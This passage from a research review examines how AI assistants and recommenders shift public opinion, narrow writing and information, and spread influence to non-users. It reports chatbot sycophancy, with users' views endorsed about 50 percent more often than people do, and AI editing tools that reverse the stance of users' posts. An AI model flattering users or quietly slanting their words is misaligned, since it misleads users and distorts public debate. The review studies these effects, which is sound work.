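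People may resist an assistant they think is partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this by having ChatGPT argue for the consensus among economists to people who held a mistaken belief. ChatGPT persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. This should limit the influence of an openly partisan assistant more than that of one with a slight lean, which few users would notice. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that telling people an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to help much.

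The 2026 paper also considers who would benefit if every campaign had access to the same few models. The companies that build the models could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Competition between campaigns wouldn't cancel that influence, because the campaigns would all be using those companies' models.

### An illustrative estimate

The steps between a conversation and public opinion multiply:

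shift in average opinion = reach × push × share that remains × share not displaced × net alignment

Reach is the share of the public who consult an assistant on the issue. Push is how far one conversation moves them, and the next term is the part of that movement that remains on voting day. The share not displaced is the part of the push that people wouldn't have received from another source. Net alignment is the share of conversations that lean one way minus the share that lean the other, so it is 1 if all assistants agree and 0 if they split evenly.

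The table shows two cases for a vote held one month after the conversations. Only some of the values come from measurements, and none describes a real election.

| Term | Mild case | Severe case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.13 | 0.41 | British survey: voters who asked chatbots about the election, and all chatbot users |
| Push (points out of 100) | 1.9 | 9.4 | Severe: average in the 2025 persuasion experiments. Mild: assumed to be a fifth of that |
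| Share that remains | 0.4 | 0.4 | GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Share not displaced | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Net alignment | 0.6 | 1 | Assumed: 80 percent of conversations lean one way, or all do |
| **Shift in average opinion (points)** | **0.03** | **1.5** | |

Assume also that opinion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, centered on the line between the two sides. The mild case then moves a tied vote to 50.06 to 49.94, and the severe case moves it to about 53 to 47. The severe case would require every chatbot user to talk with an assistant that was trying to persuade them in the same direction on the same issue.

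The two results differ by a factor of about 50. The push accounts for a factor of 5, reach for about 3, displacement for 2 and alignment for 1.7, so settling any one of these would still leave a wide range. The push is probably the least certain, because almost all the experiments measured models used to persuade, which is not how the public mostly uses them.

The mild shift is 0.0015 standard deviations, less than a third of the standard error in the experiment described earlier, which had 20,000 people in each group. Neither kind of penalty could detect a shift that small, and it would matter only in an election as close as the closest on record.

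In the severe case, the size of a per-user penalty depends on when the designer measures opinion. Right after the conversation, a typical user has moved 9.4 points, so a penalty with a tolerance of 5 applies to 4.4 of them. A month later, the same user is only 3.8 points from where they began, so the penalty is zero, although the vote has still shifted by six points.

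## Whether AI systems narrow the range of views and culture

An AI system can give each person more variety while reducing variety across the public as a whole. Researchers found this pattern in online shopping before chatbots existed, and more recently in creative writing. A per-user penalty handles this pattern poorly because no individual has lost variety. The evidence that the public loses variety is strongest for how people write, weaker for the information they get, and weakest for what they believe.

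### Shoppers who branch out in the same direction

In the 2000s many people expected recommenders to lead shoppers away from hits and toward niche products. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed why the opposite could happen. In their model, a store sells one white product and one black one, and a customer left alone buys white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and customers follow its suggestion with probability r. The next customer therefore buys white with probability

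p(1 − r) + r if white is ahead, and p(1 − r) if black is ahead

White's market share eventually settles at one of these two values. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, it rises from 90 to 93 percent. With p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, it ends up at either 89 percent or 14 percent, depending on which product happens to get ahead early. A strong recommender can thus give most of the market to the product that fewer people would have chosen.

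To study variety, Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products. They measured sales concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales.

| | No recommender | Standard recommender | Recommender that discounts popular items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
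| Different items bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

The standard recommender reduced variety for individuals and for the market. The other recommender led each person to buy a wider range of items, but sales still became slightly more concentrated because it sent similar people to the same new products. But when simulated customers had previously relied on a best-seller list, which pushed the Gini coefficient to 0.85, both recommenders made sales less concentrated.

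Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested the idea with data from a two-week randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, covering 1.1 million visitors and 82,290 products. Recommendations based on what other customers had viewed or bought made both views and purchases more concentrated than they were without recommendations. The variety of each person's purchases didn't clearly change, but fewer than 1.5 percent of visitors bought anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about individuals. Niche products sold more than before but lost market share because popular products gained even more.

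*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a later experiment on Spotify that had the opposite result. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, and the others got podcasts that were popular in their demographic group. Personalization reduced the variety of each person's listening by 11.5 percent but raised the variety across all users by 6 percent. The comparison group in effect got a best-seller list, so the result fits the earlier simulation. Spotify's personalized system would do worse than the popularity-based one under a penalty for lost individual variety, but better under a penalty for lost collective variety.

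### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser found the same tension when people write with AI. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), they asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

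Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, roughly a measure of how publishable they were. Writers who scored as least inventive on a word-association test gained the most.

Doshi and Hauser also compared each story's embedding with the average of the other stories in its group, on a similarity scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.9 points, and access to five raised it by 0.7. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories people wrote alone. The effect is modest and comes from one model and one short task. Doshi and Hauser compare it to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the ideas but readers get a narrower range of stories.

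Other experiments found similar effects. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, describes one in which co-writing with a language model made authors' argumentative essays more alike. In another, people who used a model to generate ideas came up with more similar ideas as a group, even though each felt more productive.

### Narrower wording

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest study of whether this happens outside the laboratory. It covers more than 880,000 texts, most of them from three collections that span the release of ChatGPT in November 2022: Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers scored each text's complexity from five features, such as vocabulary richness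 and sentence structure, then calculated how much the scores varied between texts each month.

Variance could have fallen after 2022 for many reasons, so Sourati and colleagues used three methods to separate AI use from other trends. First, they estimated the trend before ChatGPT's release and tested whether it changed afterward. It changed in all three collections, though variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release and fell almost three times as fast afterward.

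The second method used detection software to estimate the share of AI-written texts in each month, then tested whether adding that share to past variance improved predictions of later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news articles. These results are evidence about timing and do not prove that AI-written texts caused the changes in variance. The Reddit result is also fragile because the test looked back 20 months in a series of only 83 months.

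In the third method, an experiment, the researchers had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". In most combinations of model, instruction and collection, the variance fell by 21 to 50 percent. In one combination it rose, though perhaps by chance. Because the experiment compared the same texts before and after rewriting, no outside trend could explain the difference.

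The figure of 21 to 50 percent therefore describes what happens when a model rewrites every text, not how much more uniform public writing has become. If rewriting cuts variance by 30 percent and a fifth of writers use it, overall variance falls by 6 percent. If rewriting also raises average complexity by half a standard deviation, the new gap between users and non-users adds back 4 percentage points, so variance falls by only 2 percent. The full 30 percent drop would appear only once everyone used the tool. A company that monitored variance could therefore see little change until adoption was nearly complete.

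Rewriting also made authors' traits harder to infer from their writing. Software trained to do this on the original texts did worse on the rewritten versions and more often mistook Republican members of Congress for Democrats. Some of the drop may have occurred because the software was not trained on rewritten text.

The experiments provide strong evidence that AI assistance narrows the range of writing styles. They provide much less evidence about whether it narrows the range of opinions, because the rewritten texts kept almost all of their original meaning.

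### Narrower information

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of what 27 language models, released between late 2022 and 2025, tell people. The researchers asked each model about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 wordings. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million individual claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims for each topic, using the same formula as for the effective number of positions. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 Google results per topic.

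| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, given search results to draw on | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Every model gave less varied information than the search results did, and GPT-5's was about 16 percent less varied. (The search results were 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5's information, which a University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), misstates as GPT-5's being 18.7 percent less varied.) The true gap is probably wider, since the researchers had only a small sample of the web.

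But variety has increased substantially over three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, and two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3, made the largest gains over the previous generation. Models released since then may have closed more of the gap. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more, so scale alone doesn't explain the improvement. Giving models search results greatly increased variety, though that benefit could shrink if AI-written pages came to dominate the web.

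Some information is more at risk than the averages suggest. Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles more for none.

This is good evidence that models give a narrower range of claims than the web does on the same questions. It is weaker evidence that people now learn a narrower range of things, because few people read 40 search results, and one chatbot answer may contain more than the single page they would otherwise have opened. The measure also ignores accuracy, so an assistant scores lower for leaving out a conspiracy theory that appears in the search results.

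### One assistant and 90 countries

An assistant may have its own position on moral and political questions. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with people in 90 countries on 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree about them. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles, called its constitution.

Claude's answers most resembled those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Pourdavood asked each question five times, and Claude gave the same answer every time for 40 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers. On 31 of the 47, its answer was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For instance, it rated homosexuality 10 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while the national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02.

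The finding sounds more extreme than it is because it compares a single respondent, the AI system, with averages. Many people in tolerant countries answer 10, which also puts them outside the range of the averages. For public opinion, it matters more that one AI system's views reach users everywhere.

Pourdavood also rewrote the survey questions as requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Adding "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries hardly affected the position implied by Claude's advice, which didn't change at all in three quarters of the comparisons. A separate instance of the same model rated the advice, and a human who checked 40 of the ratings mostly agreed with them. A fuller description of the user's culture might have had more effect. Pourdavood cites earlier work in which telling GPT models to answer as someone from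 a given country brought them closer to that country's views in 71 to 81 percent of cases.

A steady position could pull many cultures together in the following way. Suppose users everywhere move a share c of the way toward the assistant's position, ν. Each country's average then becomes

new average = (1 − c)·(old average) + c·ν

and the gap between any two countries shrinks to 1 − c times its old size. If c is 0.1, the country at 1.12 on the homosexuality question rises to 2.01, the one at 9.02 rises to 9.12, and the gap between them narrows from 7.90 to 7.11. This is the same kind of contraction as the repeated 5 percent pull toward the center, except that here ν is beyond every country's average, so all the countries also move in the same direction. An assistant that instead adopted each country's average as its position would leave the gaps between countries alone and narrow opinion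 only within them.

Whether to penalize this depends on the subject. Claude also gave parents beating their children the lowest possible rating, below every country's average. A penalty for reducing differences between countries would discourage an assistant from giving the same advice on that subject everywhere. Pourdavood notes that people who think some principles are universal see uniform advice as a virtue, while those who value cultural variety see it as a limitation.

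The study measured Claude but not its users, so the value of c is unknown. The pull would also be weaker if people used several assistants with different positions. Pourdavood suggests the pull could compound as new models learn from text that earlier ones helped write.

### Whether beliefs are converging

Direct measurements of belief are scarce, and the most relevant ones don't show convergence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which groups of citizens discuss policy questions with one another. After talking with a model, participants moved an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models shifted beliefs in much the same way as the polls had, but the standard deviation of participants' opinions rose by 0.11 and 0.10 points after the conversations, whereas it had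 fallen by 0.13 after the polls.

The increase is small, and it comes from single conversations. Still, it shows why researchers shouldn't infer converging beliefs from converging writing styles. A company that measured agreement by how similar its users' writing was might conclude that opinion was narrowing when it was spreading out.

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it, could push people's views apart. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' beliefs and opinions almost 50 percent more often than other people do. If people on opposite sides are all told they are right, they have less reason to move closer together and may grow more confident in their opposing views.

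But a sycophantic assistant can still bring people together. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary assistant made participants' choices less polarized even though it was sycophantic. More sycophancy, with everything else equal, increased polarization. Only 2.4 percent of the experts surveyed had predicted both results. The assistant probably pulled participants together by giving them similar information and pushed them apart by agreeing with each of them.

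A simple model shows how the two could balance. Suppose an assistant pulls each user a share c of the way toward the center and pushes them a share s further in the direction they already lean. The spread of opinion is then multiplied by

1 − c + s

With c = 0.10 and s = 0.04, the spread shrinks by 6 percent. If the company makes the assistant more agreeable and s rises to 0.12, the spread grows by 2 percent. A modest change in training can therefore reverse the effect on the public, so a measurement from one version may not hold for the next.

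Commercial pressure could raise s, but the evidence on what users want conflicts. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that users consistently trust and prefer sycophantic chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested they were less keen to use it again.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions with and without a language model taking part. When group members already agreed, a model instructed to be neutral kept their views from becoming as extreme as they otherwise would have. A model that tailored its arguments to each person's profile had the largest effect on opinions. Simulated people may be easier to persuade than real ones, but the results suggest that a language model could narrow or widen the range of opinion depending on whether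 it addresses everyone alike.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that assistants fitted to each user's beliefs could leave the public without common facts to debate, while training one assistant on everyone's pooled preferences could make people's views more uniform. The paper recommends limited personalization with explicit requirements for diversity. Those requirements would need to cover the range of views across the public as well as the answers each user receives.

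## Whether the influence reaches people who do not use the system

People who change their minds after talking to an assistant also talk with friends and colleagues, some of whom have never used one. Spillover is the change in opinion that reaches these non-users. A per-user penalty covers only a system's users, so it leaves out spillover. A population penalty includes spillover only if the designer measures opinion across the whole public, not just among users.

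A model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 shows how much a sum over users can miss. It resembles the rule in Lanzetti and colleagues' model, with other people in place of the feed:

new opinion = λ·(original opinion) + (1 − λ)·(average opinion of the person's contacts)

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, meaning the weight they give their original opinion, not the weight of a penalty. Suppose a fifth of the public uses an assistant that moves their original opinions 5 points toward "for", that λ is 0.3, and that everyone listens equally to everyone else. Average opinion rises by 1 point. Once opinions settle, each user has moved 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 points and each non-user 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. There are four non-users for every user, so non-users account for 56 percent of the total change, and the penalty misses all of it. Talking to non-users also reduces each user's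 shift from 5 points to 2.2, so a penalty with a tolerance of 3 points would miss the users' change too.

In this example, conversation spreads the shift among people without increasing the average. An AI system that edits what people write to one another can increase the average, because it adds its own influence to every exchange.

### How far editing moves a post

Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each post by comparing its embedding with those of texts people had labeled "for" or "against" the topic. They combined five such classifiers, which together matched the human labels on 87 percent of social media posts. Their main results cover only posts that stayed on the same side after editing, because they reasoned that nobody would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

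Reversals were common, though. Google's gemma-3-12b-it turned 61 percent of the posts against feminism into posts the classifiers scored as favorable, and reversed fewer than 1 percent of those in favor. For OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the figures were 19 percent and 1 percent. One post that scoffed at electing a woman over 60 as president became a tribute to experience. A careful user would catch a change like that, but a hurried user might not. Some of the reversals may be scoring errors.

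A model's stated opinion on a topic only partly predicted the slant it added when editing posts, with a correlation of 0.41. On atheism, the models gave favorable opinions when asked directly but made the posts they edited less favorable to it. A company that tests its assistant only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss the slant it adds to posts that other people read.

### The AI as an invisible neighbor

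To see what happens when edited posts circulate, Tsirtsis and colleagues put the AI between the people in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Everyone now reads their contacts' opinions after the edit described earlier, m·x + (1 − m)·ν, which pulls them toward the AI's neutral position ν. Substituting this into the rule gives

new opinion = λ·(original opinion) + m(1 − λ)·(contacts' average) + (1 − m)(1 − λ)·ν

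With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the three weights are 0.30, 0.63 and 0.07. The editing has the same effect as giving each person one more contact, an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always ν. This neighbor's weight of 0.07 is small, but it applies in every exchange.

Call the average shift from editing everyone's original opinion once the one-off bias, B. If ν is half a standard deviation toward "for" from the public's average, B is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations. In the first step people give 70 percent weight to what they read, so average opinion moves 0.7B. In the second step, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of that movement carries over, and editing adds another 0.7B. Continuing in this way gives

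0.7B·(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 0.7B / 0.37 ≈ 1.9B

For any λ and m, the ratio of the lasting shift to the one-off bias is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The drift of 0.05 therefore grows to about 0.095. If the spread of opinion stays the same, a tied vote becomes about 54 to 46 instead of 52 to 48.

If only a fifth of people use the editing tool, and everyone again listens equally to everyone else, average opinion moves by 0.022 standard deviations. Non-users move as much as users do, because the tool changes what other people read and not what its user believes. A sum over users misses four fifths of the effect, and an experiment comparing users with non-users on the same network would find no difference.

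The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. The second assumption holds for pairs of friends who influence each other equally, but not for a celebrity with millions of followers. The formula also assumes that the AI edits every post with the same m and ν, and that nobody changes contacts or becomes more stubborn while opinions settle. Finally, it assumes that readers take the edited text at face value. The shift would be smaller if they recognized AI prose and discounted it.

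### When other people weaken the shift

By the same formula, conversation makes the shift smaller than the one-off bias whenever m(1 − λ) is less than λ, which is always true if people give at least half the weight to their original opinions.

| Stubbornness λ | Ratio with light editing (m = 0.9) | Ratio with heavy editing (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
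| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Heavy editing has a lower ratio but a larger total effect. At λ = 0.3, changing m from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the lasting shift from 0.095 to 0.27 standard deviations, because the one-off bias is five times as large. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose 0.3 as a setting for their main simulations, not as an estimate of how stubborn people are, so it is unclear whether a real network amplifies or dampens a slant.

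In the model, the AI moves someone toward "for" only if ν is further toward "for" than the average view of their contacts. It moves someone whose friends are all strong supporters toward "against". If half the public lives among supporters and half among opponents, with ν midway between them, the two pulls cancel in the average and the AI mainly narrows the range of opinion.

An assistant may also have less influence when people talk with others unlike themselves. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* simulated 50,000 discussions. A model instructed to be neutral changed average ratings by 0.123 points on a five-point scale in groups of similar people, but by 0.069 in networks that included people with different profiles. The measure counts differences in either direction, so chance variation between runs inflates both figures. Every simulated person consulted the AI and remembered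 only the last four exchanges, so the study can't show how far an effect spreads to people who don't use the AI.

### Simulated networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the model on a real Twitter network of 81,306 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links to relax some of the formula's assumptions. Influence was uneven, stubbornness varied from person to person, and only some people used the AI. The edits followed the patterns they had measured in gemma-3-12b-it instead of a straight line. Each simulated person began in one of two camps, centered at 0.25 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

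When 40 percent of people started on the "for" side of abortion, average opinion stayed on the "against" side if nobody used the AI and rose as more people used it. When 60 percent used it, opinion always shifted in the direction of the AI's slant. The shift was largest, up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, when the public was almost evenly split and the AI favored the smaller side. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

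The figure of 8.9 describes an extreme case, because the linear formula can produce it only if λ is about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people give about nine tenths or more of the weight to what others say. In a variant where people became less stubborn as their contacts disagreed with them more, the average moved less toward the AI's side. Small changes in how the simulated people behave can therefore affect the result as much as the AI does.

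Platforms also put AI between people by using it to explain posts, as X does with "Explain this post". In the audit described earlier, 35 percent of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts supported the post's position and 10 percent opposed it, while most of its claims about pro-life posts were supportive and 4 percent were opposed. The guideline about mainstream narratives accounted for 20 percentage points of the 24-point difference in support. In the model, rewording that guideline shifts ν, and people who click the button would pass the effect on to readers who never do.

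AI agents can also join a discussion directly. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated 200 people with language models, giving each a history of opinions from real Reddit users. They then added 80 agents that argued against the majority for 50 rounds. The simulated people encounter the agents by reading their posts. They don't use an AI system in the ordinary sense, so a penalty summed over users would not include any of them.

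The effect varied widely by topic. The share of people against capitalism rose from 2 to 35 percent, while the share against feminism rose from 0 to 0.5 percent. He and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger consensus on feminism, but that doesn't fit their baseline, which shows broader support for capitalism (89 percent) than for feminism (80 percent).

In the abortion simulations, groups of 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect. When the researchers withdrew 80 agents after 10 rounds, opinion returned almost to where it would have been without them, but after 30 rounds, an extra 5.5 percent of people were still against abortion at the end. In a smaller population of 50, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10 to 43 percent, so reach seems to matter more than the number of agents. These results assume that the opinions language models express change as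 people's do. Real people can also leave a thread that agents have flooded.

### Experiments with real people

The largest experiment on spillover predates modern assistants and concerns voting, not opinion. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested a Facebook reminder to vote during the 2010 American congressional elections. About 60 million people saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button, and a control group of about 613,000 saw nothing. Using public voting records for 6.3 million users, the researchers found that the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points.

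Bond and colleagues then compared the friends of people who had seen the reminder with the friends of people in the control group. Each close friend who had seen it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. People had about ten close friends on average, so the small effects added up. Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. Comparing recipients with the control group would have measured only the direct effect.

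The ratio between the two is uncertain because the direct effect has a standard error of 0.17 points. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

Ordinary friends, who made up 93 percent of Facebook friendships, had no detectable effect on whether people voted, though they did affect who clicked the button. The Twitter simulations assume that every follower link carries influence, so they may overstate how far private opinions spread if most of those links are as weak as ordinary Facebook friendships. People may also show agreement online without changing what they think, so a company that estimated spillover from posts and clicks could overstate it.

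*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, which used AI. In it, 1,265 people rated political statements, saw other people's answers and chose whom to follow. Some also saw a chatbot message that was tailored to them and designed to be accurate. The ratings of people who saw the message moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. They also followed people with more accurate beliefs, whose average error was 1.55 points, compared with 2.02 for the people the control group followed.

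If that second result holds, an assistant can change whom its users listen to, a lasting effect like the one X's algorithm had on whom people follow. But the calculation favored the chatbot group. To keep the comparison fair, Proma and colleagues left out the most accurate account each person followed, which was the chatbot for people who followed it and the best human for the control group. Even if everyone had picked people at random, dropping the best of three would make the control group's other two look about 0.4 standard deviations worse than average, which could explain part of the gap.

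An assistant can also change how its users talk to others. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. After a chatbot that always agreed with them, participants voiced agreement in 49 percent of their exchanges with the person, compared with 31 percent after a chatbot that always disagreed. The disagreeing chatbot changed the minds of 59 percent of participants, compared with 31 percent for a balanced one. The human partner was a member of the research team following a script, so the experiment measured how participants behaved in the second conversation but not whether they would have influenced anyone else.

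Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, came closer to a full chain of influence. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and passed statements about whether red meat causes disease between neighbors for eight rounds, with a new participant at each position in each round. The variance of opinion fell from near 1 to 0.45 in a network of people and to 0.20 in a network that was half people and half Grok agents, where statements denying the link disappeared.

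The comparison uses only one run of each network. Across 21 runs with agents only, the variance had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is larger than the gap between the human and mixed networks. Also, half the statements in the mixed network came from Grok, so its variance partly measures agreement among the agents. And people were told to write what the group would accept, not what they believed.

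The most direct evidence on readers comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then received an AI version that they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 percent of the time and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases. Other readers who didn't know who or what had written each paragraph judged the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped.

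In a later experiment, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the writer's side than human ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and was not significant where it had changed them little. The readers hadn't used the AI, so the experiment measured an effect on non-users. However, it measured the effect only immediately after reading, and none of the readers passed it on to a third person.

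The extra persuasion pushes readers toward the view the writer already held, so it moves average opinion only if AI users lean one way overall. If 60 percent of them argue for a policy, each paragraph read adds about 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.28 points on average. This pattern also doesn't fit the linear rule in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, where editing pulls every opinion toward ν. If editing mostly makes each side sound more certain, opinions could spread apart.

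Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the distortion. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. When they generated several drafts and chose the one that software predicted would distort the writer's stance least, the added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's text only 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent. A company that counted only its own users would record the drop in satisfaction but miss any benefit to readers who don't use the tool.

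## What happens when a system learns from people it has influenced

A system's next version trains on posts, clicks and conversations from people the system has influenced. A feed that has moved its readers to the right will later learn from right-leaning clicks. This feedback loop may fade, or it may turn a small shift into a large one. Either way, the company's usual accuracy checks can show no problem.

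### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A traffic app that recommends an empty road soon fills it with cars. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with settings θ. The error a company will see after release is the performative risk:

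PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the people they are about.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, with each model judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

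A simple example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. Without the recommender's influence, 62 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B would say yes. The recommender predicts 50 + θ percent for A and 50 − θ for B and chooses content accordingly, which moves each group's actual percentage by a quarter of θ in the predicted direction. Trained on the original public, the model has θ = 12. Releasing it moves the groups to 65 and 35 percent, so retraining gives θ = 15, then 15.75, and repeated retraining converges to 12/(1 − 0.25) = 16. The optimal model has θ = 12/(1 − 2 × 0.25) = 24.

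| Model | Prediction for A and B | Actual answers of A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 62 and 38 | 65 and 35 | 0.2284 |
| Stable | 66 and 34 | 66 and 34 | 0.2244 |
| Optimal | 74 and 26 | 68 and 32 | 0.2212 |

The stable model is exactly right about both groups, although the gap between them has grown from 24 points to 32. The optimal model is off by 6 points for each group but still has the lowest error, because it pushes the groups further apart and people in a near-unanimous group are easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the company's loss.

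Retraining settles if people don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues say that a distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖

A small change in the settings can move the resulting data, measured by the Wasserstein distance, by at most ε times as much. The theorem also uses two properties of the loss function: γ, the least amount by which it curves upward, and β, the fastest rate at which its slope changes. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. In the example, ε is 0.25, and each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance to that point. Without such a condition, retraining may never converge. If people say no whenever the model predicts a yes and yes whenever it predicts a no, each retraining flips the prediction.

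A limit on ε would be little comfort if platforms influence people strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies that case by splitting people's behavior into a part s that doesn't depend on the model, such as the real quality of a video, and a part that follows the model's last prediction f with strength r:

f(t+1) = s + r·f(t)

If people's response to an item equals their own interest in it, s, plus r times the system's last prediction, repeated retraining settles at a prediction of s/(1 − r) for r between 0 and 1. When r is above 1, retraining still converges if the penalty on big predictions is large enough. The stable predictions are a positive multiple of s, so they rank items by people's own interests. For example, if a click depends 90 percent on the platform's ranking and 10 percent on quality, repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality.

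The order is guaranteed to survive only if r, the strength of the feed's reinforcement, is the same for everything. Suppose people's own interest is 10 in one kind of political content and 8 in another, and the feed reinforces them with strengths of 0.2 and 0.6. Under Hardt's formula for unequal effects, the stable values are 12.5 and 20, which reverses the order.

Opinions also don't reset between versions of a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the basic framework, the public reacts to each model as if it were the first one released. That assumption doesn't fit the users in the X experiment who kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. Other researchers have built versions of the framework with memory, which match opinion better.

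### Why a stable point looks harmless

A company normally checks a model by comparing its predictions with what users do. At a stable point, that comparison can't reveal a better model. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) liken stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model. A company can check whether a model is stable using only the data collected after releasing it, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would need to know how people would have responded to models it never released.

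Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can shape people's behavior and still pass every test of whether its predictions match outcomes, overall and within any subgroup. More thorough testing of this kind therefore doesn't rule out influence, and someone looking at the data might conclude that there was none. Such a predictor can also explain none of the variation between people. Suppose party membership used to predict people's views on a policy with 90 percent accuracy. An assistant then treats everyone as undecided and gives them all the same balanced summary, and everyone becomes undecided. Its estimate of a 50 percent chance of support is now correct for every party, age group and region, because the differences it might have learned are gone.

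The set of people in the data can change too. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender's measured performance can improve when inflammatory content drives moderates away.

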